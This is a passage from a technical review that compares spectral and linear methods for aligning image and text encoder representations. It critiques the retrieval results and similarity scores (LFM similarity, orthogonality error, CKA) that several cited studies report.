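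A functional map could in principle also transfer a probe, since a probe's scores are a function on the data. If $s_A$ lists the scores on A's graph, the predicted scores on B's graph are $\Phi_B C\,\Phi_A^\top s_A$, and one could train a new probe in B to reproduce them. This would work only for properties that are smooth on the graph. Transferring a steering vector would require anchor expansion and a fitted linear map, because a steering vector is not a function on the data.

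Detecting a concept in two models is also a weaker test than using it to change their behaviour. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains a single dictionary of features for several language models. Steering with the same feature moved every model towards the same concept, but this was only partial evidence that the feature has the same function in each model, because two models can link a feature to similar contexts and still use it differently to predict the next token.

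## Aligning image and text encoders

The models paired in the last section took the same kind of input, but an image encoder and a text encoder have no inputs in common, so each anchor has to be a photograph with its caption. Two studies have tried spectral methods on this harder problem, both using the image encoder DINOv2 and the small sentence encoder MiniLM. Sarkar concluded that functional maps work badly here, while Yacobi and colleagues concluded that spectral embeddings uncover a representation that images and text share. The two methods' retrieval scores are much closer than these conclusions suggest. The studies differ more in which other methods they used for comparison.

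### Functional maps against simpler methods

Sarkar used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, which has five captions per photograph, and refined each functional map with ZoomOut. The table shows how often the right caption ranked first for a photograph, and how often the right photograph ranked in the top ten for a caption. Guessing would give 0.1% on the first measure and 1% on the second.

| Method | Caption first, 20 anchors | 100 | 500 | Photo in top ten, 20 anchors | 100 | 500 |
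|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional map | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 25.9% |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.1% | 12.1% | 55.5% | 10.4% | 32.9% | 78.0% |
| Relative representations | 3.4% | 13.4% | 26.6% | 14.1% | 36.7% | 62.3% |
| CCA | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Adding anchors improved Procrustes alignment and relative representations far more than it improved the functional map. CCA never did better than random guessing. With at most 500 anchors and at least 384 dimensions on each side, it can find many perfect correlations that occur only by chance in the sample. For comparison, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs, ranked a correct caption first for 79.5% of the photographs.

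Using a larger basis didn't close the gap. With 50 anchors and no ZoomOut, going from 10 to 100 eigenvectors raised the share of photographs whose right caption came first only to 3.3%. When captions were used to find photographs, the share with the right photograph in the top ten fell from 4.5% to about 1%, no better than guessing. Sarkar suspects that the rougher eigenvectors add noise that hurts the search from captions to photographs more.

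The ranking rule offers a simpler explanation. If a photograph has spectral coordinates $a$ and a caption has coordinates $b$, Sarkar ranks candidates by the distance

$$\|Ca-b\|^2=\|Ca\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,b^\top Ca.$$

$\|Ca\|^2$ depends only on the photograph, so it affects the ranking of photographs for a given caption but not of captions for a given photograph. If $C$ stretches some vectors greatly, as Sarkar's 50-anchor map did, this term outweighs the others, and the photographs with the shortest mapped vectors are nearest to almost every caption. His version of ZoomOut removes the stretching by making $C$ orthogonal. With ZoomOut and only 20 anchors, the top-ten score was 8.1%. Ranking by the angle between $Ca$ and $b$ would be an easy test of this explanation.

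ZoomOut did not improve matching from photographs to captions. With 50 anchors and 50 starting eigenvectors, the right caption ranked first for 2.2% of photographs without ZoomOut and 1.7% with it. Replacing MiniLM with a larger text encoder, mpnet, gave 1.0%.

Sarkar also tested whether maps can be chained, an advantage of functional maps. He fitted one map from DINOv2 to MiniLM and another from MiniLM to mpnet, each with 20 anchors, and multiplied them. The product ranked the right caption first for 0.3% of photographs, compared with 1.3% for a map fitted directly from DINOv2 to mpnet with 20 anchors. The difference amounts to a few photographs in a single run. The direct map also scored higher with 20 anchors than the same pair of encoders did with 50 anchors in the other experiment (1.0%).

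He didn't report how well the map between the two text encoders worked by itself. Two text encoders should be much easier to align, so if that map also failed, the fault would probably lie in the graphs or the fitting rather than in the difference between images and text.

### Anchors in the test set

Sarkar drew the anchors from the same 1,000 image-caption pairs he used to measure retrieval, and apparently counted them in the score. Procrustes alignment ranked the right caption first for 2.1% of the photographs when 2% of the pairs were anchors, 12.1% when 10% were, and 55.5% when 50% were. A rotation in 384 dimensions has 73,536 free parameters, so it may have fitted most of the anchors closely. If it got all 500 anchors right in the last case, it got only 11% of the other 500 photographs right.

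Results on held-out photographs also make 55.5% look too high. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) fitted orthogonal maps to 41,391 photograph-caption pairs from COCO and tested them on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k. Averaged over twelve pairs of encoders, the maps ranked a correct caption first for 36.0% of the photographs, even though Yin and colleagues used larger text encoders and more than 80 times as many photograph-caption pairs as Sarkar. Sarkar's test was probably easier, though, because it averaged the five captions of each photograph, whereas Yin and colleagues ranked 5,000 separate captions.

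Sarkar's conclusion that Procrustes alignment beats the functional map still holds despite this problem. With 500 anchors, Procrustes alignment placed the right photograph in the top ten for 780 captions, so at least 280 of those captions weren't anchors. The functional map did this for only 259 captions, including anchors. The same argument works for 20 and 100 anchors. The size of the advantage on held-out photographs is unknown.

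### The spectral universal embedding

Yacobi and colleagues assume access to a few captioned photographs and thousands of other photographs and captions with no known matches. Their pipeline, the spectral universal embedding (SUE), has three steps.

1. Build a neighbour graph for each side separately, with 100 neighbours per point and cosine distances. Then train one SpectralNet network per side to compute the graph's ten smoothest non-constant patterns. Every photograph and every caption now has ten spectral coordinates. This step needs no pairs.
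2. Fit CCA to the known pairs. It turns the ten coordinates on each side into eight that correlate as strongly as possible between a photograph and its caption. This resolves the arbitrary signs of the eigenvectors and any mixing among them.
3. Train a small network to shift one side's points until the two clouds of points have the same distribution. This step again needs no pairs.

The last step minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

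$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,x')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,y)+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y,y'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are random points from one cloud, $y$ and $y'$ are random points from the other, and $\kappa$ is a similarity that falls with distance. The first and last terms measure how tightly each cloud is packed, and the middle term measures how close the clouds are to each other. For a suitable $\kappa$, the total is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (The training formula in the paper lacks the factor 2, though the definition includes it.)

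The team tested SUE on 400 held-out pairs from each dataset. Their main baseline was a contrastive network, trained only on the known pairs to give matching items similar vectors and non-matching items different ones. A random ranking would put the right item in the top ten 2.5% of the time.

| Dataset and task | SUE, first | SUE, top ten | Contrastive, first | Contrastive, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
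| Flickr30k, 500 pairs, caption to photo | 5.75% | 32.75% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Flickr30k, 500 pairs, photo to caption | 4.25% | 32.00% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| COCO, 100 pairs, caption to photo | 5.25% | 33.25% | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| COCO, 100 pairs, photo to caption | 5.75% | 34.25% | 1.5% | 13.0% |

On COCO, the contrastive network needed about ten times as many pairs to match SUE. However, Yacobi and colleagues say in an appendix that they used 600 pairs for CCA on every dataset, which conflicts with the 100 and 500 in their results.

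They also removed parts of the pipeline to see which ones mattered. These are the top-ten scores for finding a caption's photograph:

| Alignment | Flickr30k, raw vectors | Flickr30k, spectral | COCO, raw vectors | COCO, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 8.75% | 1.50% | 4.25% |
| Network only | 3.75% | 5.50% | 2.00% | 3.75% |
| CCA only | 4.50% | 30.25% | 7.75% | 31.50% |
| CCA and network | 4.75% | 32.75% | 9.75% | 33.25% |

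Nearly all of the performance comes from CCA on the spectral coordinates. The network adds 2.5 percentage points on Flickr30k, or ten photographs out of 400, and it achieves almost nothing without CCA. So SUE depends on its few paired examples, and the distributions alone don't determine the alignment.

The "unpaired" data are also more closely matched than the name suggests. The team took captioned photographs, removed a random 10% of the images and a random 10% of the captions, and shuffled the rest. About nine in ten of the remaining photographs therefore still have their caption in the text set. Separately gathered collections would be less alike, so the distribution-matching step might pull together points that don't correspond.

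### What separates the two studies

The scores most likely to be quoted from these studies, 4.3% for the functional map and 32.75% for SUE, measure different things. Sarkar's figure is how often the correct caption ranked first, while the figure from Yacobi and colleagues is how often the correct photograph ranked in the top ten. The two methods perform similarly when compared on the same measures.

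| Finding a caption's photograph on Flickr30k | Functional map, 500 anchors | SUE, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 400 |
| Anchors kept out of the test | apparently not | yes |
| Right photo first | 6.1% | 5.75% |
| In the top five | 17.9% | 22.00% |
| In the top ten | 25.9% | 32.75% |

The smaller set of candidates favours SUE, since the top ten places are 2.5% of 400 photographs but only 1% of 1,000. Including anchors in the test favours the functional map. It's unclear which method would do better in a fair comparison. Both used the same encoders, so the encoders can't explain any difference that remained.

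The amount of unpaired data may well matter. Yacobi and colleagues found that retrieval on Flickr30k improved as they added more. Each of Sarkar's graphs had 1,000 points, whereas Yacobi and colleagues had 27,794 unpaired items per modality. Nobody seems to have tested a functional map between images and text on graphs that large.

Another possible cause is the way each method relates the two bases. CCA on spectral coordinates is close to fitting a functional map with spikes as descriptors. Suppose CCA kept all ten dimensions and multiplied the coordinates by invertible matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The corresponding functional map would be

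$$C=Q_B^{-1}Q_A.$$

Nothing pushes this $C$ towards the diagonal, so a smooth pattern among the photographs can map to any mixture of the ten text patterns. Sarkar's fit includes the commutativity penalty, which discourages mixing between different frequencies. He argues that the penalty harms retrieval, but this is a conjecture because he never fitted the map without it. Running CCA on his spectral coordinates would be a simple test.

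The effects of the other differences are also unknown. Yacobi and colleagues used 100 neighbours and ten eigenvectors, while Sarkar used 15 neighbours and at least 50 eigenvectors in his main tests. Sarkar's ten-eigenvector map found the right photograph in the top ten for only 4.5% of captions, so a small basis isn't enough by itself, but that map had only 50 anchors, while SUE had 500 pairs.

Sarkar suspects that the information images and captions share doesn't lie mainly in the smooth patterns. SUE's results count against this. With only ten smooth patterns per side and a linear fit, SUE ranked the right photograph in the top ten for 30% of captions. The smooth patterns clearly contain shared information, though they may leave out much that would help retrieval.

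### Whether the spectral step is needed

Yacobi and colleagues compared SUE with CCA on the raw vectors, but not with Procrustes alignment. The CCA comparison is a weak test because 500 pairs are too few to rule out accidental correlations among DINOv2's 768 dimensions. Reducing each side to ten dimensions removes this problem, but a spectral embedding is only one way to do that. They tried an autoencoder instead, which scored 2.75%, about the same as guessing. They didn't report a test with principal components, the most obvious alternative.

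Sarkar's results allow a rough comparison with the missing baseline. With 500 anchors and no unpaired data, Procrustes alignment placed the right photograph in the top ten of 1,000 candidates for at least 280 (56%) of the 500 captions that weren't anchors. SUE reached 32.75% with the same encoders and number of pairs, from only 400 candidates. Sarkar's averaged captions may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. With 100 anchors, the same calculation gives at least 25% for Procrustes alignment, so any advantage of the spectral step is more likely to appear with 100 pairs or fewer.

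More direct evidence comes from *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), which also combines a few pairs with many unpaired items but has no spectral step. It first fits a linear map to the pairs, using a form of CCA that stays stable in high dimensions. It then trains a layer on top of each encoder so that the similarities between unpaired photographs and captions stay broadly consistent with that map. On the 400-item tests that Yacobi and colleagues designed, it put the right photograph in the top five for 63.3% of Flickr30k captions, against 22.0% for SUE. On COCO the scores were 35.0% and 18.3%. With only eight output dimensions, as in SUE, it still scored 48.8% on Flickr30k and 28.8% on COCO. Stronger encoders might explain part of the gain, because most of the team's other experiments used much larger ones.

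Roschmann and colleagues also tested simple linear methods on raw vectors, with 10,000 pairs. On COCO, averaged over both directions, Procrustes alignment ranked the right item first 21.1% of the time, and the stabilised CCA 21.5%. So CCA doesn't need a spectral basis once it has enough pairs and some protection against accidental correlations.

Even 100 pairs can be enough to fit a linear map if the text encoder is strong. Yin and colleagues aligned DINOv2 with text features from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 350 times as many parameters as MiniLM. With 100 pairs, an ordinary linear map ranked only 2.4% of the captions above the right one on average.

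### Matching eigenvalues, mismatched eigenvectors

Sarkar regards his retrieval results as less important than what the two spectra reveal about the encoders. He divides each list of 50 eigenvalues by its largest value and measures the typical difference between the two lists:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac1{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\frac{\lambda^A_i}{\lambda^A_{50}}-\frac{\lambda^B_i}{\lambda^B_{50}}\right)^2}=0.043.$$

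Sarkar concludes that the two encoders capture a similar amount of structure at each scale. But on average, less than 5% of the squared weight in each row of the fitted map was on the diagonal, so the individual eigenvectors didn't match. He calls this combination the "spectral complexity-orientation gap".

The claim about eigenvalues is weaker than it sounds. The formula doesn't use the pairing of photographs with captions, so the distance would still be exactly 0.043 if every caption were attached to the wrong photograph. A small value therefore can't show that the encoders agree about any particular photograph. Sarkar's own reference value for nearly isometric shapes is below 0.01, and the first ten eigenvalues, which belong to the broadest patterns, differ by up to 30%. He also gives no distance for unrelated datasets, so it's hard to tell whether 0.043 is unusually small.

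The claim about eigenvectors depends on the 50-anchor map, which stretches functions more than any real matching could. SUE shows that two sets of eigenvectors can span similar patterns even when they don't match one by one. The spectral coordinates retrieved little before alignment, but after a linear fit they retrieved the right photograph far more often than chance. If the smooth patterns on each side are mixtures of much the same underlying ones, the diagonal of $C$ can be weak even though the encoders have a good deal in common.

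Sarkar acknowledges that his study covers only one image encoder, two text encoders, 1,000 photographs and one graph setting, with a single random seed for the retrieval results. He nevertheless describes the gap as a property of the representations themselves and says that more anchors, a larger basis or another text encoder don't close it. His evidence is that retrieval stayed poor, but he reports the eigenvalue distance and the diagonal for only one pair of encoders and one number of anchors.

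### Do image and text models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or something else. Sarkar takes the similar eigenvalues as support for the hypothesis. Yacobi and colleagues rely on a version of it when they assume that random walks on the two graphs behave alike.

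Huh and colleagues based much of their case on shared neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images as candidate neighbours. For DINOv2 and a language model, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 candidates to 0.8% with 15 million. The overlap remained stable for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data.

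This is because ten neighbours out of 1,024 form a broad group, such as pictures of cars. With millions of candidates, the nearest neighbours in the image model are cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. Both sets are sensible, but they rarely overlap. When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the candidates, the agreement held steady as the number of candidates grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that the overlap no longer rises much as language models improve.

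This fits the spectral results rather well. The smoothest patterns on a neighbour graph separate broad groups, so they should be what the two encoders share. An alignment built from them should find the right region more often than the right item, and SUE ranked the right photograph first for only about 6% of captions but in the top ten for a third. The large differences in Sarkar's first few eigenvalues needn't contradict this, because an eigenvalue reflects how well separated the groups are, not which items belong to them.

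Agreement between encoders is useful to measure even when it is limited. Roschmann and colleagues measured the neighbour overlap of several pairs of encoders before aligning them, and it correlated at 0.95 with how well retrieval worked afterwards. Someone choosing encoders could therefore compare candidate pairs quickly with a modest set of captioned images.

Yin and colleagues put shared geometry to a harder test by aligning images and text with no pairs at all. Their starting method alternates between guessing which photograph goes with which caption and fitting a rotation to those guesses. They kept the captions of the training photographs out of the text set, so no correct match was available. On 21 pairs of encoders with five random seeds each, 68 of the 105 runs failed. (A run failed if, on average, more than 5% of the captions ranked above the right one.)

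The team then combined the vectors of seven image-encoder versions into one image space and those of three text encoders into one text space. A rotation between the combined spaces succeeded in all 105 cases. Fitted without captioned photographs, it ranked a correct caption first for 22.0% of photographs on Flickr30k, compared with 36.0% for maps fitted to 41,391 pairs.

That is good evidence for shared geometry in everyday photographs and their captions. The same method did no better than chance in two specialised domains, medical scans (including X-rays) with captions and molecules with text descriptions. A usable linear map existed in both, especially for molecules. A rotation fitted to true pairs ranked 15% of the captions above the right one for scans, and 5.6% of the descriptions for molecules. But wrong maps scored higher on the matching objective than the maps fitted to true pairs,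 so a better search wouldn't have helped.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised language models but only 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their common architecture rather than from training. DINOv2 and MiniLM are both transformers, so comparing the eigenvalues of their untrained versions would be a useful check on Sarkar's result.

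*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looks for convergence in how representations affect a model's output. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely aligned these directions between vision and language models. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision–language model's representation of part of an image changed the object that the model reported there. This intervention tests the effect of representations as well as their geometry, but it is weaker evidence about encoders not trained jointly, because a vision–language model learns from images and text together.

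## Scoring similarity from the map

Besides matching items, a functional map can show how similar two latent spaces are. If the spaces are isometric, $C$ is orthogonal and, when no eigenvalue repeats, diagonal, so similarity can be scored by how close $C$ is to that form. Fumero and colleagues proposed one such score, and Sarkar proposed two more. Two of these three scores can be perfect even when the smooth patterns of the two spaces barely overlap. The overlap is easy to compute when the matching items are known, and it is a form of CKA.

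### Three scores

The LFM similarity of Fumero and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=1-\frac{\|\mathrm{off}(C^\top C)\|_F^2}{\|C^\top C\|_F^2},$$

where $\mathrm{off}$ replaces the diagonal entries with zeros. The columns of $C$ are the images of A's patterns, and the entries of $C^\top C$ are the inner products between these images. The score is therefore 1 when A's patterns land on functions that are perpendicular to one another. Its lowest possible value is $1/k$, which occurs when all $k$ patterns land on a single function with equal strength.

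Sarkar's orthogonality error and diagonal dominance are

$$\epsilon=\frac1k\,\|C^\top C-I\|_F,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{C_{ii}^2}{\sum_j C_{ij}^2}.$$

The first measures how much the map changes the lengths of functions and the angles between them. The second is the share of row $i$'s squared weight that lies on the diagonal, and Sarkar averages it over the rows.

Under an isometry with no repeated eigenvalues, the LFM similarity and the mean diagonal dominance are both 1, and the orthogonality error is 0. Repeated eigenvalues affect only the diagonal dominance. For example, if two patterns share an eigenvalue and the software returns them rotated by 45 degrees in one model, each of their rows has a diagonal dominance of 0.5.

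Perfect scores don't prove an isometry, because none of the three formulas contains the eigenvalues. An isometry's map must also commute with the Laplacians, which one can check with

$$\frac{\|C\Lambda_A-\Lambda_BC\|_F}{\|C\|_F}.$$

Sarkar lists commutativity error among his diagnostics but reports no value for it.

### The overlap between two smooth subspaces

When both graphs contain the same items and the matching is known, $C=\Phi_B^\top\Phi_A$. Any unit-length function that A's basis can represent has the form $\Phi_A a$, where $a$ is a unit vector, and any such function for B has the form $\Phi_B b$. The cosine of the angle between them is

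$$(\Phi_B b)^\top(\Phi_A a)=b^\top C\,a.$$

The largest value of $b^\top Ca$ is the largest singular value of $C$. It is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two smooth subspaces, which are the sets of functions that the two bases can represent. Each later singular value is the largest cosine between functions perpendicular to those already chosen. The singular values are all 1 when the two models have the same smooth functions, and all 0 when every smooth function in one model is perpendicular to every smooth function in the other.

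Averaging the squares of the singular values $s_i$ gives a natural measure of overlap,

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k s_i^2=\frac{\|C\|_F^2}{k}.$$

This is the average share of a smooth function's squared length that survives the move from A to B. It is also linear CKA, computed on the spectral coordinates instead of the original vectors:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\Phi_A,\Phi_B)=\frac{\|\Phi_B^\top\Phi_A\|_F^2}{\|\Phi_A^\top\Phi_A\|_F\,\|\Phi_B^\top\Phi_B\|_F}=\frac{\|C\|_F^2}{\sqrt k\,\sqrt k}.$$

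CKA requires each column to have mean zero over the items. The non-constant eigenvectors of the plain Laplacian meet this condition because they are perpendicular to the constant vector. Those of the symmetric normalised Laplacian are instead perpendicular to the vector with entries $\sqrt{d_i}$, so the equation is exact for them only when all degrees are equal.

Other familiar measures also depend only on the singular values. If the bases are centred, the singular values are the CCA correlations between the two sets of spectral coordinates, and the overlap equals the mean squared CCA correlation defined in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). The squared Procrustes distance, another measure in that paper, is $2-\frac2k\sum_i s_i$ when each basis is scaled to have Frobenius norm 1.

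Linear CKA similarly compares the principal components of the two sets of vectors, but weights each one by its variance. The spectral overlap instead gives the $k$ smoothest patterns equal weight and the rest none. Weighting pattern $i$ by $e^{-\lambda_i\tau}$, as in heat diffusion, would soften this cut-off and make the result less dependent on $k$.

### Perfect scores for poor matches

The table compares the scores in six cases. The figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from either paper, and those for unrelated bases are approximate averages.

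| Case | LFM similarity | Orthogonality error | Mean diagonal dominance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isometry, no repeated eigenvalues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one-to-one matching, complete bases | 1 | 0 | varies | 1 |
| Three-point chain with two points swapped, $k=2$ | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 |
| $C=0.1\,I$, $k=50$ | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated bases, 3,000 items, $k=50$, constant pattern dropped | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
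| The same with the constant pattern kept | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

When the bases are complete, $C$ is orthogonal for any one-to-one matching, so the LFM similarity is 1 for every pair of models. With truncated bases, the score depends on the degree of truncation, so scores computed with different values of $k$ or different sample sizes aren't comparable.

Truncation doesn't solve the problem. If $C=0.1\,I$, then $C^\top C=0.01\,I$ has no off-diagonal entries, so the LFM similarity is still 1. Yet every angle between the two subspaces is about 84 degrees, and a smooth function on A keeps only 1% of its squared length on B, less than the 1.7% expected from two unrelated bases. The LFM similarity doesn't measure how much of each function's squared length is kept, because it divides by the size of $C^\top C$. Diagonal dominance has the same weakness because it divides by the size of each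 row.

The three-point chain with two points swapped shows the same fault. Its truncated map is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.5)$, so the LFM similarity and the diagonal dominance are both perfect, even though the swap changes which points are neighbors.

Unrelated bases don't score near zero either. If the entries of $C$ behave like independent random numbers, the expected LFM similarity is about

$$\frac{k+2}{2k+1},$$

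or 0.51 for 50 patterns. Keeping the constant pattern raises this to 0.99. Both models share that pattern, so $C$ has one entry equal to 1, while the other entries are typically around 0.02. The single large entry then accounts for nearly all of $\|C^\top C\|_F$. Fumero and colleagues use the first 50 eigenvectors, including this one. A pair of related models can therefore get a lower score than an unrelated pair.

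The LFM similarity also depends on which eigenvectors the software returns. If A's two patterns in the chain example shared an eigenvalue, the software could return them rotated by 45 degrees. The smooth subspaces would be the same, but the score would fall from 1 to 0.74. The singular values, and hence the overlap, would not change.

### The LFM similarity is not a metric

Fumero and colleagues state that their score gives a proper distance, which would let researchers compare whole collections of latent spaces. A distance must be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Z can't be greater than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. The natural candidate is $1-\mathrm{sim}$, which is 0 for identical spaces.

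The score fails the symmetry condition. Reversing the direction of a known matching replaces $C$ with $C^\top$, so the score uses $CC^\top$ instead of $C^\top C$. For example, if $C$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.5)$ followed by a 45-degree rotation, the score is 1 from A to B and 0.74 from B to A.

The published proof avoids this difficulty by replacing $C^\top C$ with $C$ partway through. It then assumes complete bases to prove the triangle inequality. But with complete bases, the original score is 1 for every pair, so the distance between any two models is 0.

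Even the replacement quantity, $\|\mathrm{diag}(C)\|_F^2/\|C\|_F^2$, breaks the triangle inequality. Take a plane with three bases, X, Y and Z, at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The map between two bases is a rotation by the angle between them, $\theta$, so the diagonal share is $\cos^2\theta$ and the distance is $1-\cos^2\theta$. This gives

$$d(X,Z)=0.75,\qquad d(X,Y)+d(Y,Z)=0.25+0.25=0.5.$$

The last step of the proof relies on a diagonal share being at most 1, which isn't enough to establish the inequality. Maiorca, who co-wrote the original paper, repeats the score in his thesis but not the claim that it is a metric.

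For known matches, a genuine distance between the smooth subspaces is easy to obtain:

$$\sqrt{k-\|C\|_F^2}=\frac1{\sqrt2}\,\|\Phi_A\Phi_A^\top-\Phi_B\Phi_B^\top\|_F.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary distance between two matrices, so it satisfies both conditions. This makes it the better choice for clustering models or placing them on a map.

### The scale of the orthogonality error

The orthogonality error does reflect lost length, but its scale is misleading. For a map computed from true one-to-one matches, the eigenvalues of $C^\top C-I$ lie between $-1$ and 0, which limits the error to $1/\sqrt k$. With 50 patterns, the error can only range from 0 to 0.141.

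Sarkar gives values below 0.1 as typical of nearly isometric shapes. At $k=50$, this standard is very lenient, because if $C=c\,I$, the error falls below 0.1 as soon as $c^2$ exceeds 0.29. A map that loses 70% of every function's squared length would therefore pass. Dividing by $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$ would put the error for true matches on a scale from 0 to 1 for any basis size.

The error of 70.15 for Sarkar's image and text encoders is far outside this range, so it describes his fitted matrix and not the encoders. The mean diagonal dominance comes from the same matrix, so it should be read with the same caution. It is below 0.05, where two unrelated bases would average 0.02.

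Diagonal dominance can also be low when two models agree, because patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix or swap places. It would be safer to count all the weight that lands on patterns with similar eigenvalues, and to report how close the eigenvalues must be to qualify as similar.

### Finding where two spaces disagree

The eigenvectors of $C^\top C$ can show which items the two models arrange differently, which a single score can't. If $v$ is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue $s^2$, the function $\Phi_Av$ has length 1 on A and its image has length $s$ on B. One can colour A's items by $\Phi_Av$, or B's items by $\Phi_BCv/s$.

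Fumero and colleagues use the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue to locate distortion. This makes sense for surfaces, where a function gets longer if it sits on a region the map enlarges. But on a graph whose nodes all count equally, a true one-to-one matching never makes a function longer. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to the function the map preserves best, and distortion appears at the smallest eigenvalues. In the swapped chain, the constant pattern has eigenvalue 1 and the disturbed tilt has eigenvalue 0.25.

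Estimated maps can lengthen functions, for instance when many points of B share one match in A, so the eigenvectors from both ends of the spectrum are worth plotting.

### Matching layers across ten networks

Fumero and colleagues first tested their score with a check that Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA. They trained ten small convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random initializations on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they used the score to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth if the score works.

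The LFM similarity picked the right layer 99.8% of the time, CKA 99.6% and CCA 41.4%. Random guessing among the nine layers would be right 11% of the time. The CCA figure is for features averaged over image positions, which made CCA more stable and improved its result.

The difference between the LFM similarity and CKA is negligible. If the team compared every network with every other in both directions, the percentages correspond to two mistakes in 810 choices for the LFM similarity and three for CKA.

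The check can still rule out bad measures. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitching layers trained to perform the task often failed it. Very distant layers sometimes scored as more similar than corresponding ones, and a layer sometimes scored as more similar to a different layer of the same network than to itself. Fitting the stitching layer directly to the target representation avoided these faults.

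However, the test depends only on the order of the scores. The heat map of LFM similarities between layers has a scale from about 0.5 to 0.8, and the test can't show whether 0.8 means close agreement or 0.5 means none. The networks tested also differ only in their random initialization, so the test gives no evidence about scores for different architectures or kinds of data.

### Moving one class away from the others

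The second test concerns a known weakness of CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving part of the data can greatly change CKA, even when a linear classifier could still separate the classes.

Fumero and colleagues followed this design. They took the representations just before the final classification layer of a CIFAR-10 network and fitted a support vector machine to separate one class from the rest. They then moved that class directly away from the boundary, by distances of up to 80, and compared the original representations with the moved ones. CKA fell as the distance grew. The paper describes the LFM similarity as stable, and Maiorca adds that it dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78.

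CKA falls because, once the class is far away, its distance from everything else dominates the second model's table of similarities. A direct calculation shows that if the ten classes start as tight, equally spaced clusters, CKA approaches $1/3$ as the distance grows, whichever direction the class moves in.

The plateau in the LFM similarity probably comes from the neighbour graph. Moving a whole class doesn't change the straight-line distances within it, so once the gap is too wide for any point to have a nearest neighbour on the other side, moving the class further doesn't change the graph. Any score computed from that graph, including the overlap, would level off too. The test therefore provides little support for the LFM formula in particular.

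It's also hard to say whether 0.78 is a high score, because unrelated bases of 50 patterns can score from about 0.51 to 0.99, depending on how strongly the two constant patterns match. The team reported no scores for shuffled items.

The distortion plot gave a clearer result. Fumero and colleagues coloured a two-dimensional picture of the data by the map's first singular component, and the highest values fell on the class they had moved. CKA gives a single number for the whole dataset, so it can't directly show which class had moved.

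### When a score should change

Fumero and colleagues argue that the original and moved representations should count as identical for classification, because the classes remain separable. This is reasonable if the score is meant to show whether a new linear classifier could separate the classes. But the rest of the network was trained on the original positions, and a class that has moved 80 units may lie far outside the range of inputs its final layer was trained on. The team didn't report the network's accuracy on the moved data.

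Other uses depend directly on distance. A detector that flags inputs far from the training data would flag the whole class. Someone comparing a model before and after further training might want to know whether one topic has moved away from all the others, and a score that levels off early can't distinguish a modest move from a very large one.

A score can also be too insensitive. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), CKA still indicated high similarity after researchers removed enough principal components from a representation to cut accuracy by over 15%. A test should therefore check both that the score stays stable under harmless changes and that it falls when a change does harm.

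In Fumero and colleagues' noise test on digit representations, the LFM similarity and the retrieval score fell together. This is some evidence that pairs of models with higher similarity scores are easier to align, but it comes from one dataset and one kind of damage, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds generally.

Every score based on distances between raw vectors is affected by some harmless changes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function, with unequal scaling and duplicated features among the causes. Rescaling some features can also change which points are nearest neighbours, so this problem partly affects scores from a functional map too.

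### What to report

Most similarity studies run the same inputs through both models, which already gives the matching. These studies should compute $\Phi_B^\top\Phi_A$ directly, because estimating a map from anchors only adds error. The full list of singular values is then the most useful result, with the overlap as a summary. It should be reported with $k$, $n$, the graph settings and the treatment of the constant pattern. The commutativity error adds information about whether patterns keep their frequencies.

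If the purpose is to judge an estimated map, some known matches should stay out of the fit. Let $\Phi_A^H$ and $\Phi_B^H$ contain only the rows for these held-out items, in the same order. An independent map is

$$C_H=\arg\min_C\|\Phi_B^HC-\Phi_A^H\|_F^2.$$

This needs many more held-out items than patterns. Sarkar's data would leave 950 pairs for 50 patterns, which is plenty. If the fitted map scores badly and $C_H$ scores well, the problem is in the estimation. If both score badly, the two smooth subspaces probably differ, at least with those graphs.

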